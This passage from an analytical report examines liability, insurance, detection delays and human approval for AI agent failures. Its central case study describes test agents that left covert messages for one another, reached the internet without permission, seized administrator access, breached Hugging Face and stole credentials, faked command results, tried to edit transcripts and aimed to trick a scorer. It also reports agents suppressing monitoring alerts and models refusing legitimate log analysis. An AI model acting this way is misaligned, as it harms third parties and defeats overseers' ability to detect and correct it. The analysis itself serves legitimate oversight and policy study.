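Suppose a firm asks a coordinating agent to cut its storage bill. The coordinator asks another company's agent to list every file that nobody has opened for a month, and a third company's agent to delete everything on the list. The deleted files include tax records that cost $100,000 to reconstruct. The list was accurate, and the third agent deleted only what was on it. Neither the firm nor the coordinator had said that some unused files must be kept. All three developers can argue that their agents did what they were asked. A court would need the messages between the agents to test those arguments, and Srinivasan writes that such exchanges typically go unlogged.

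She finds that existing doctrines fit badly. The product liability rules on component parts assume that a manufacturer chose the parts in advance, and the employment rule depends on someone having authorised the act. AB 316 doesn't determine which of the companies should pay. Joint and several liability would help the victim by letting him collect the full amount from one company, but he would still have to prove that company was at fault.

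Srinivasan proposes compulsory logs of every handoff, recording which agent acted, who built it, what instructions it received and what it produced. Each agent would also need a verifiable identity, so that log entries can be traced to a company. OpenTelemetry, a project that sets conventions for monitoring software, has laid some of the technical groundwork by publishing a standard way to record agents' actions. One of Srinivasan's options for dividing the loss is to presume that the coordinating agent's developer bears primary responsibility unless the developer can show otherwise.

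One practical advantage of the presumption is that a developer that kept poor records could not rebut it. The developer also designed how its agent chooses specialists. The presumption could be unfair if a specialist had a defect that no coordinator could detect, though a good log might show that this had happened. Logs could also show that the coordinator left out any warning about tax records, but a court would still have to decide whether a carefully designed agent would have included one.

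### When the party at fault has no money

Lawyers call a party judgment-proof if it has too little money to pay what a court orders. A victim may win the full $100,000 from a deployer with $10,000 in the bank and never see the other $90,000. This affects prevention as well as compensation. Suppose a deployer's agent has a 1 in 50 chance each year of causing a $100,000 loss to outsiders, and a $500 safeguard would remove the risk. The expected loss is $2,000, so the safeguard is well worth buying. But a deployer that can lose at most $10,000 faces an expected payment of only $200. If a party's assets are *A*, liability gives it a reason to take a precaution costing *C* only when

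*C* < *p* × min(*L*, *A*).

Replacing negligence with strict liability wouldn't solve the problem of a liable party that can't pay. The problem is worst for proposals to make deployers pay, because many deployers are small firms, and an owner can also keep a risky business in a separate company with few assets.

When one party can't pay, some American courts and statutes spread the shortfall among everyone left, including a careless victim, instead of putting it all on the victim or on the other defendant. Nguyen and colleagues found that they usually divide it in proportion to fault. If the restaurant owner can't pay his 70% of the electronics shop's $100,000 loss, the shop owner's 10% and the AI company's 20% become one third and two thirds, so the company pays about $66,700. If the restaurant owner's share were split equally, which is much rarer, the company would pay $55,000.

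Large developers can pay a $100,000 award far more easily than a restaurant owner can, but they too may be unable to cover the losses from a disaster. *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms* (Criddle and Harris, 2025) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were considering using investors' money to settle claims because insurers were reluctant to cover the full risk. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reported that Anthropic had warned, in the filing for its stock market listing, that the losses from a catastrophic incident could exceed what insurers can cover. The company also disclosed in the filing a $1.5 billion copyright settlement that its insurance had not fully covered. Holding developers liable therefore deals with the judgment-proof problem better for ordinary losses than for the largest ones.

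### Whether insurance covers agents

A deployer with $10,000 in assets and a suitable $1 million insurance policy could pay the $100,000. The insurer could charge less if the deployer restricted its agents, which would restore some of the incentive to be careful. But many firms can't currently be sure that their policies cover agents.

In July 2026, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that certifies and insures agents, published a report on this uncertainty with co-authors from Anthropic and OpenAI. It found that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI lay in "silent" cover, meaning conventional policies that neither include nor exclude AI (PYMNTS, *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*). Insurers had mostly not charged for this risk. Some people in the industry called such warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell new products,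 and AIUC does sell such a product. But Allianz Commercial, an established insurer, also warned in November that confirmed AI claims understate the true exposure because losses are hidden inside cyber, liability and other existing policies (Rosanes, 2026, *AI losses are hiding inside existing policies, Allianz Commercial warns*).

An insurance policy that doesn't mention AI may help a customer if the insurer agrees to pay, but it may also lead to a dispute just when the customer needs the money. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) describes this risk for both a firm's own losses and claims by third parties.

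Some insurers are now explicitly excluding AI. Since January 2026, a standard American form has allowed them to exclude bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury caused by generative AI from general liability policies, according to Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*. This may make little difference to a firm whose agent wipes someone's database, because general liability policies commonly don't count electronic data as property. Tom's Hardware's *Major insurers move to avoid liability for AI lawsuits* reports that AIG, WR Berkley and Great American have asked regulators to approve exclusions of their own. According to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*, courts have not settled how broadly such exclusions apply, and small and medium-sized firms are the most exposed because they often have no specialised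 cover.

A firm that lost data would probably turn to its cyber policy, but agents complicate insurers' definitions of a hack. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database used a valid token, so an insurer whose policy required unauthorised access might refuse to pay. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) describes insurers reviewing their wording after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that agents had escaped tests and attacked other companies, though the attacks caused no reported damage.

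In October 2026, the Financial Times reported that insurers were preparing for claims worth millions of dollars over AI agents that escape their developers' control. According to 金融界's *英媒称保险公司正准备应对因AI代理“失控”而引发的数百万美元索赔* (2026), a Chinese summary of the report, insurers and their lawyers were studying whether insurers would have to pay if such incidents led to lawsuits. They also worried about suits against executives such as OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei, which directors' and officers' insurance might cover. These are expectations about future claims, so they are weak evidence of what insurers will eventually pay. Directors' and officers' insurance is a poor source of compensation for most victims, because it mainly covers claims over how executives ran a company, often brought by its shareholders.

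Insurers have reason to be cautious, because a single fault could cause losses at many firms at once. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 firms, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance a year of a $100,000 loss. If the losses are independent, the insurer should expect about ten claims a year, costing $1 million, and will see more than twenty only about once in 600 years. Now suppose all the firms use the same model, and the risk comes from a faulty update that would hit them all at once. The average cost is still $1 million a year, but it comes as a single bill of $1 billion, which few insurers could hold enough money to pay. The risk from agents presumably lies somewhere between these extremes. In a guide for risk managers, the insurer Chubb expects that losses may become more correlated, partly because firms depend more heavily on the same suppliers.

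Other companies see an opportunity in insuring AI. AIUC combines insurance with audits against its own safety standard, AIUC-1, according to Fortune's (2025) report on its launch. An insurer has a reason to audit strictly, at least if it keeps enough of the risk itself. CFC, an established insurer, has begun to write AI explicitly into some of its policies. But insurers normally learn what to cover and charge from years of claims, so early prices for agent insurance are partly guesswork. IAPP's *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape* notes that even cyber insurance, with about 20 years of substantial history, is still young by the industry's standards.

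### Evidence that would separate the three positions

Insurers could eventually provide some of the best evidence on who should pay, because they see claims from many deployers using the same models. They would need to record the model, the agent's permissions and the state of the firm's backups for each claim. If firms using the same model had very different losses depending on their permissions and backups, that would favour making the deployer pay. If losses rose or fell with each new version of a model, for careful and careless firms alike, that would favour making the developer pay.

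Data on how often victims win awards they can't collect would also help. If small deployers often defaulted, deployer liability would need to be backed by compulsory insurance, like the insurance most drivers must carry. The alternative would be joint and several liability, which in practice would shift many of those losses to developers, who are more likely to have money. If defaults were rare, proportionate liability would compensate victims nearly as well, without making a company with 20% of the fault pay 90% of the loss.

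A new version of the jury experiment could treat the developer and the deployer as separate parties and let jurors deliberate in groups. If jurors mostly transferred the agent's share to a small deployer, even where only the developer could have prevented the harm, the case for a fixed rule making developers liable would be stronger. If they instead assigned that share to whichever party could have prevented the harm, legislators could more safely leave the division to juries.

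The contract view depends heavily on the price of insurance. A 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a $100,000 loss costs $100 a year on average, so a small firm could reasonably buy a policy at $150, and leaving the loss with the customer would be easier to defend. If insurers excluded agents or charged $1,000 for the same cover, advice to buy insurance would be of little use. A policy that covers only the customer's own losses also doesn't protect strangers. That takes liability insurance as well, which a customer with few assets has little reason to buy unless the law requires it.

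## How late detection changes the size of the loss and who carries it

Many losses grow until somebody stops the agent, so their size depends partly on the detection delay, the time between the agent's first harmful action and the moment someone able to stop it notices. Most of the examples so far have left out this delay and used a fixed loss, such as $100,000.

### Three patterns of harm

Some harm is immediate. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, so only precautions taken beforehand could have helped. Late discovery can still make such a loss worse, because firms don't keep backups forever. Suppose a firm keeps daily backups for 30 days, and an agent deletes a folder that staff rarely open. If they notice on day 29, they can restore the folder in an hour, but by day 31 all the remaining backups date from after the deletion and can't restore it.

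Other harm grows steadily. If *L*₀ is the immediate loss, *r* the further loss each day and *t* the number of days before anyone notices, the total is

*L* = *L*₀ + *r* × *t*.

Suppose an update causes a shop's pricing agent to undercharge on 200 orders a day, by $15 each. The shop loses $3,000 if it finds the error after one day and $42,000 if it takes 14. A daily check that caught the error after one day instead of 14 would save $39,000 each time. If the chance of such an error is 1 in 50 a year, the check is worth up to $780 a year. Five minutes a day of an employee's time, at $30 an hour, costs about $625 over 250 working days, so the check is only just worth making.

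Harm compounds when other systems act on an agent's error. Suppose an agent enters the wrong details in ten supplier records and other programs copy from them, so that the number of wrong records grows by 30% a day. Each wrong record costs $15 to correct.

| Days undetected | Undercharged orders (steady) | Wrong records (compounding) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3,000 | $195 |
| 14 | $42,000 | $5,900 |
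| 28 | $84,000 | $232,500 |

The compounding error looks trivial for two weeks, so a busy firm might reasonably put off fixing it. Its growth would eventually slow because the firm has a limited number of records, but by then the repair could cost far more than the steady error ever did.

### How many errors pass before an audit finds one

A firm that can't review every action can audit a random sample. If auditors review a share *q* of all actions and recognise a share *d* of the errors they review, each error has a chance *q* × *d* of discovery. The average number of errors before the first discovery is about

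1 / (*q* × *d*).

When *q* is 2% and *d* is 80%, that is about 62 errors. If the auditors checked orders as they came in, the shop would reach that number in under eight hours and lose about $930. The actual number depends a good deal on luck. The auditors have an even chance of finding an error among the first 43, but a 1 in 10 chance of missing more than 140 before they find one.

The same audit is nearly useless for rare errors. If the agent from earlier examples does something destructive once in 10,000 tasks, a firm that gives it 20 tasks a day would have one destructive act every two years. By auditing 2% of tasks, the firm would take about 125 years to find one. Staff would notice a missing database without any audit, but they might not notice a private file sent to the wrong client. A developer that audited 2% of tasks across 2,000 such firms would find its first case in about 16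 working days. This is a reason to give developers some responsibility for monitoring, though many firms would object to a developer reading their files.

The calculation also assumes that auditors have the same chance of recognising every error. If they always recognise four kinds of error and never recognise a fifth, *d* may still average 80%, but errors of the fifth kind will continue indefinitely. The assumption fails more badly if the agent conceals what it has done.

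### The intrusion at Hugging Face

The delays in the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026 are unusually well documented. The agents came from an internal OpenAI test of how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, they ran without the safeguards the company uses in its products. A research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release did most of the damage. The case is therefore weak evidence of how quickly a shop or a bank would notice a failing agent. But OpenAI had security staff, monitoring tools and a strong reason to watch these agents, and it still missed what they were doing.

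The warning signs began in May, when agents in training runs started leaving messages for one another in an internal file service. By 26 May some agents had reached the internet without permission, and an internal team noticed around that time. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged agents taking the same cybersecurity test that later led to the intrusion. On-call staff traced the activity to the test and advised that there was no need to stop it. When the file service failed on 4 July, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. The responders took the service offline, closed the gaps they had found, and let the tests resume on 7 July. According to the report, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand how significant the messages were.

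By 8 July agents were on the internet again, and on Saturday 11 July they entered Hugging Face's systems. The harm compounded over the weekend. On the first day agents collected credentials and shared them with one another. On Sunday they used credentials to collect more, and early on Monday they copied private source code. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) summarises Hugging Face's own reconstruction, which places the last recorded action on Monday afternoon, after the security team had cut network access.

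Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its data. On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its internal systems, and investigators found credentials belonging to Hugging Face. Willison (2026) reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials on 20 July, Hugging Face had already done so because the intruder had used them. OpenAI then realised that the intruder was its own agent, and it told the public on 21 July.

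| From | To | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI team sees unauthorised internet access, about 26 May | Agents enter Hugging Face, 11 July | About 46 days |
| On-call staff let the test continue, 27 June | Agents enter Hugging Face, 11 July | 14 days |
| Agents enter Hugging Face, 11 July | Hugging Face cuts them off, 13 July | About 2½ days |
| Agents enter Hugging Face, 11 July | OpenAI recognises them as its own, 20 July | 9 days |
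| Alert at OpenAI, 19 July, 12:03 UTC | Responders begin stopping the tests, 17:37 UTC | 5½ hours |

Press coverage focused on the nine-day delay, but Hugging Face had ended the intrusion after two and a half days. The rest of the delay mostly hurt OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on 19 July agents read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's systems, and that another internal model regained administrator access using material earlier agents had left behind. Even a prompt alert helps only if somebody acts on it. According to the technical report's timeline, the agents read the secrets more than two and a half hours after the alert and almost three hours before responders began stopping the tests.

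The delays that mattered for Hugging Face came before 11 July. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. It also says the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI was assessing its own system on a case it had already studied. If it is right, better monitoring would have spared Hugging Face the whole loss.

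### Where the accounts differ

Reuters reported on the delay a month before OpenAI published its report. CTech's *OpenAI took days to realize its own AI agent breached Hugging Face* carries a version of the Reuters story, in which unnamed sources say that OpenAI realised its role only after Hugging Face's announcement and that staff found clues in internal logs over the weekend of 18 and 19 July. Reuters could not establish why they looked. OpenAI attributes the discovery to an alert and says that nothing connected it to Hugging Face at the time. A court might well care which account is right, because a company whose own monitoring found the problem looks more careful than one that searched its logs because of a news story. Reuters also reports that the companies first communicated around 20 July, whereas OpenAI dates its first enquiry to 17 July. According to Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't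 realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*, OpenAI complained of several inaccuracies in the Reuters story but did not specify them.

Hugging Face's accounts of how it detected the attack are not entirely consistent. *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that an AI-assisted system found the compromise by connecting separate signals. In noze's summary of the later timeline, several security tools produced signals, but nobody connected them or raised their priority while the attack was running. Perhaps the system connected them, but late. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing the Wall Street Journal, says that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, which would put detection within hours of the first entry. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the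 week, which suggests that the weekend had slowed it down.

Hugging Face and OpenAI also measure the damage differently. Hugging Face stresses in its timeline, as summarized in Schneier (2026), *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, that the agents opened no customer content except five datasets connected with the test. OpenAI counts what the agents reached inside Hugging Face, including 41 production servers and four private code repositories. Both accounts can be true, but OpenAI's is the better guide to what Hugging Face had to repair.

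*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises what METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, found in about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work. About 1,200 agents exchanged messages, and 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR and Redwood found that the agents had already worked out a way to cheat within four hours, and that most of the attackers wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it into accepting their answers. Hugging Face had instead inferred that the agents came to steal the test's solutions, and OpenAI's explanation is similar.

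This explanation makes detection look harder, because an agent trying to fool a scorer has a reason to falsify its records. In more than 7% of the transcripts, agents had faked the result of a command. The trials that METR and Redwood saw were easy to notice, and they rarely found agents trying to deceive people. The agents also tried to edit past transcripts, but METR and Redwood did not see them alter the master copies.

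However, METR and Redwood could not judge whether OpenAI should have acted sooner. Their agreement with the company covered only 7 to 13 July and excluded its safeguards and its response. They took no payment, but OpenAI chose the dates. OpenAI's own account of the decisions in May and June is therefore the fullest available. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's report also omits the instructions it gave the agents. Those instructions would help a court decide how far the agents had departed from their task.

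### What each side bore

Hugging Face has described its losses mainly in terms of work rather than money. The largest task was probably rebuilding its infrastructure. *SEC536*, SANS's description of a security training course, says the company rebuilt roughly a third of it. Users of other services were also harmed. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that the agents broke into four accounts on four services.

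| Party | Known costs | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Rebuilding systems, replacing credentials, outside forensic specialists, staff working around the clock, copied source code | Hugging Face, SANS and OpenAI |
| Hugging Face's users | Time spent checking accounts and replacing access tokens, as a precaution | Hugging Face |
| Holders of the four other accounts | Misuse of their accounts and whatever checks and repairs followed | Forlini |
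| OpenAI | Rebuilding its own systems, outside advisers, halting work on the research model, a delayed release of its Astra model, a subpoena from Alabama | OpenAI and Axios |

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million in computing power to help build cyber defences for Hugging Face's wider community, so the figure is not an estimate of the loss. *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had not agreed by 27 July. On 31 July, Delangue said the two companies were having "good conversations" and that he didn't want to sue. *Hugging Face Doesn’t Want to Sue OpenAI. It Does Want $100 Million* (Novak, 2026) quotes him as saying that a company of about 200 people didn't necessarily have the legal resources or want to spend its time that way.

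In September a non-profit group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, did sue, asking a California court to bar OpenAI and its agents from entering computer systems without permission. The group relies partly on AB 316, seeks no damages, and says the hack forced it to divert staff and money (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). OpenAI calls the case completely without merit. Hugging Face is not a party, so even a complete victory would not compensate it, and the state's own suit against OpenAI may not either. Unless it settles with OpenAI, Hugging Face will probably bear most of its loss itself.

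### Who should answer for the delay

OpenAI was both developer and deployer, so the case can't show how to divide responsibility between the two. The shop with the faulty pricing agent is a better guide to ordinary deployments. Suppose the developer's update was defective, but a reasonably careful shop would have noticed its falling income after three days. Ignoring any liability cap, the developer could then fairly owe the first $9,000 and the shop could bear the other $33,000. Courts already reason somewhat like this. A victim generally can't recover a loss that it could have avoided with reasonable effort.

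The answer changes if the agent's activity log listed the correct prices while customers paid the lower ones. A deployer can supervise only what it can see, and Clifford Chance found that many contracts give the customer no right to inspect logs. A developer whose product conceals errors should therefore bear the loss for longer. The problem may also occur outside tests. In early October OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to Boone. It would be hard to call a customer careless for missing an alert that the agent it bought had suppressed.

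What OpenAI's staff knew also affects a negligence claim against the company. Before anyone there had seen a warning, the claim would have to challenge its monitoring in general. After 27 June, the claim could focus on a particular decision by people who had looked at the activity and let it continue. Courts usually treat what employees learn at work as known to their employer, so OpenAI would gain little by arguing that its leaders hadn't understood the messages. People familiar with its testing told Reuters that the company often runs several evaluations at once, making it hard for staff to watch every system. That explains the delay but is a weak excuse, because the company decides how many tests to run.

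OpenAI has a stronger defence on causation. It interrupted the agents' activity on 5 July and repaired the weaknesses it had found, but the intrusion still followed within a week. Hugging Face would have to show that stopping the tests on 27 June would have led OpenAI to discover more than it did in July. This is plausible but hard to prove without records of what the responders knew.

Hugging Face might in turn bear a share of the loss for noticing late. It had security signals that it didn't connect, and an old configuration error gave the agents much wider access than they should have had. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, by skybrian, reproduces an excerpt in which the company accepts that a capable human attacker could have found the same flaws. Under contributory negligence, those facts might defeat its claim entirely. That would be harsh, because Hugging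 Face stopped the intrusion a week before OpenAI recognised it. The signals were also hard to read, because the few actions that mattered were among about 17,600, most of which failed.

Another developer's safeguards also hindered Hugging Face's analysis of the attack. The company asked Anthropic's models to help, but they refused much of the work because the logs contained real attack commands. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model, which it ran on its own computers. Nobody has said how much time the company lost to the refusals, and it is unclear whom it could ask to pay for that time.

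### Logs, notice and incident reporting

A log helps only if the agent can't alter it and investigators can read it. The agents seem to have been unable to alter OpenAI's master transcripts, but Hugging Face had trouble reading the logs because the agents had encoded much of their traffic. According to noze, a simple search of the logs recovered only a quarter of the stolen secrets investigators eventually identified. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes the company as saying reconstructing the actions by hand was impractical, so it used AI for that too. The EU's AI Act will require deployers of high-risk systems to keep automatically generated logs for at least six months, but an agent that sets a shop's prices would not normally count as high-risk.

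A warning matters most when one party learns of a fault that others can't see. Suppose the developer of the pricing agent learns of the defect from other customers on the second day and tells nobody, and the shop finds it on day 14. A prompt warning would have limited the shop's loss to $6,000, so the developer's silence accounts for the other $36,000, even if a careful shop would have noticed part of that loss. The case for making the developer pay the $36,000 doesn't depend on whether anyone was at fault for the original defect.

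Existing notice duties often start only when a company becomes aware of a problem. Under the EU's data protection law, a company normally has 72 hours to report a personal data breach after learning of it. A company that doesn't look for problems may therefore meet the deadline easily. OpenAI did well on this test, telling Hugging Face on the day it made the connection and the public a day later. A legislature that wanted faster detection could start the reporting period when a reasonably careful company would have noticed the problem, though regulators would then have to argue about that date in every case.

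Incident reporting rules have a similar gap. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. But The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that these duties begin once a model is on the market, which the main model in this case never was. It is less clear whether they covered GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July and which METR and Redwood think accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. Delangue wants the law to make companies publish records of what their engineers asked for and what the agents did. METR has called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

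OpenAI has changed its rules. Its monitoring system is now meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity, and the most serious alerts reach a responder at any hour. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that such an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. On 27 June, responders let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. The new rule will interrupt some harmless work, but this is often worthwhile. For example, if a pause costs $5,000 and a real incident left running costs $500,000, pausing is worthwhile whenever the alert has more than a 1% chance of being real.

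### What detection times would reveal

In the known cases, the delay before detection ranges from seconds to months. Anyone looking at PocketOS's system would have seen the deletion immediately, but a May attack on RubyGems, a service that distributes software, came to light only after July, according to the non-profit's complaint. Novak reports that Anthropic disclosed intrusions by its own models after OpenAI's admission prompted it to carry out an audit. Disclosure dates are imperfect measures of detection, since a company may know about an incident long before it says so. The known cases also probably understate the usual delay, because they exclude failures that nobody has noticed.

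Incident reports would be more useful if they gave four times for each failure: when the agent first did harm, when a tool or person first picked up a signal, when somebody understood the signal, and when the agent stopped. If most of the delay came before the first signal, the most likely cause would be the developer's logs and alerts, at least where the deployer had switched them on. If most of it came after a signal had reached the deployer, the deployer should usually be held responsible for the additional loss. Reports would also need to estimate the loss at each time, because a week's delay matters far more when harm is compounding.

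Firms could measure the recognition rate *d* directly by planting harmless errors among an agent's actions and counting how many the auditors find. A court or insurer could then compare a firm's monitoring with that of similar firms, instead of judging it with hindsight after a loss. The Hugging Face case lacks an independent account of what OpenAI's staff knew on 26 May, 27 June and 5 July, and what they could have done about it.

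## Whether human approval stops harmful actions

On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff looked at what the company's agents were doing and let them continue. At an approval gate, the user makes a similar judgement before the agent acts, often within a few seconds. If the user approves an action that does harm, the developer can argue that the user accepted the risk, but that argument is fair only if the user had a real chance to prevent the harm.

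### What approval can add

The best argument for approval is that people know things about their own work that an agent doesn't. Suppose an agent tidying an accountant's computer asks to delete a folder called "old drafts". The command is ordinary and fits the task, so an automated check might well allow it. But the accountant may remember that the folder holds the only signed copy of a client's accounts. Approval also shows who made the decision, and a person who expects to answer for the result has a reason to read the request.

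People seem to look harder at risky requests. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners about the permission requests they get from agents. About 77% said they were more careful when an agent asked to write, delete or gain extra privileges. However, only 48% said they read requests carefully, 21% said they approved by default, and 34% said they had become less careful over time. These figures are self-reported, so people's actual habits are probably somewhat worse.

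The opposing view is that approval becomes a reflex and mainly shifts blame to the person who gave it. Poorly designed approval prompts are part of the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that problems with user review contributed to the failures in 105 of 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of those 105, users had let the agent act without asking, often because the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts. In 31 reports, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever the script contains.

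Frequent approval requests may also leave reviewers with too little attention to catch a dangerous one. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a reviewer who sees five requests a day with one who sees 500 and approves the three-hundredth without thinking. The first reviewer may stop more harm despite seeing far fewer actions. This result comes from a model of fatigue, not from observations of real reviewers.

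### Anthropic's experiment with planted commands

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a much larger test on people. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a specially built environment. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not what the vendor was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never actually ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

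The testers blocked 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated check, a separate AI model that reviews each action, blocked 937, or 89%. The company reports that the check blocked 800 commands that a person had approved, while people blocked only six that the check had allowed. The other figures in the table are calculated from these by subtraction.

| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
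|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a command had to pass both the check and a person, the two together would have blocked 943. The person's contribution on top of the check is therefore

6 / 1,053 ≈ 0.6 percentage points,

which raises the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. Adding the check to a person, by contrast, raises it by 76 points. People also did badly on exactly the commands where a second opinion would have helped. They blocked about 5% of the 116 that the check missed, against 13.6% overall, perhaps because the same commands were hard for both to recognise.

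Even a 0.6-point improvement can justify the cost of human review if the possible loss is large. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 is dangerous, and a programmer who costs $60 an hour spends ten seconds reviewing each one. Reviewing all 10,000 costs about $1,670. Without an automated check, the programmer has a 13.6% chance of stopping the dangerous command, so review is worth the cost if the command would do more than about $12,000 of damage. With the check, the damage would have to exceed about $290,000. This may be why Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

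Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is a natural explanation for the decline, although the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Fatigue can't be the main reason for the poor overall result, because about 83% of testers approved the dangerous command even early on.

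Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial reason to want fewer prompts. The testers were also working outside their own projects and had no data to lose, so they lacked the knowledge that is the best argument for human approval. An automated check, meanwhile, should most easily recognise commands that are obviously dangerous. A project's owner would probably do better than 13.6%, but it is hard to say by how much. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that the check is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but notes that it would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

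### Experiments in which people did better

The strongest evidence that human approval helps comes from a preregistered experiment with people who don't work in software. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) asked 113 participants to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. The 34 participants who had to approve or block each action blocked 59.6% of the unrequested actions and allowed 94% of the actions the task required.

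Participants' choices also varied sensibly. Only 21% approved a public post saying that the user was travelling, while 88% approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight. Some may have welcomed the extra call, so not every approval was a mistake. But 35% let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet, which nobody had asked it to do.

Another group in Yan's experiment set rules in advance for whole categories of action, such as spending money. They mostly chose "ask me", then approved so many requests that their rate of blocking overreach was about 20 points lower than that of people who decided on each action individually. Both groups felt about equally in control. A developer that offers detailed permission settings therefore can't assume that customers who use them have protected themselves.

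Whether approval stops a harmful action also depends on what the approval prompt shows. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoices into a file and asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks harmless, so an ordinary prompt gives the user no sign that sending the file would break the instruction.

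In one experiment, 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests from an AI agent, half of them unsafe, and each volunteer saw one of four kinds of approval prompt. Those who saw only a short description of the action approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests. Adding the exact details of the action cut this to 43.3%, and adding the user's original instruction and a full log cut it to 32.5%. Also stating the combined consequence of the agent's steps cut it to 24.2%, although this last reduction could be due to chance. As the prompts became more detailed, the median decision time rose from 16 seconds to 33, and people refused slightly more harmless requests.

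| Experiment | Reviewers | Harmful or unwanted requests | Share blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | One per session | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | 20 volunteers | 6 of 12 | 45.0% |
| Yan, every action approved | 34 people outside software | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, consequences shown | 20 volunteers | 6 of 12 | 75.8% |

The rarity of bad requests probably explains part of the gap. People who see one at every second or third prompt have a good reason to keep checking, whereas Anthropic's testers saw only one in a whole session. Real agents seldom propose anything disastrous, so Anthropic's experiment is closer to ordinary use in this respect. Yan's participants, and the volunteers who saw the two fullest prompts in the study by Hossain and colleagues, had the advantage of knowing what the user wanted, as owners do. Therefore,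 13.6% is probably too low for an owner who understands the project, and 60% too high for the same owner at the hundredth prompt of the day.

These results matter for deciding who should pay, because the developer writes the approval prompt. If the prompt leaves out the fact that makes an action harmful, the user's approval is weak evidence of carelessness. Approval should count for much more if the prompt states plainly that the command will delete the live database and its backups.

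A user's sincere belief that they checked the work is not much help to a court. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 programmers work with a coding agent that sometimes wrote code with a hidden defect. The programmers fixed the defect in only 28 of 71 tasks. When they missed it, they still rated their confidence in the result at four or five out of five in 79% of cases. The time they spent was a better guide, averaging 10.8 minutes when they caught the defect and 5.8 when they didn't. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) likewise found that a new display of agents' actions raised users' confidence, especially when those users were wrong.

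### Evidence from real work

Anthropic also examined real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. An AI model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious unintended harm, comparable to deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check.

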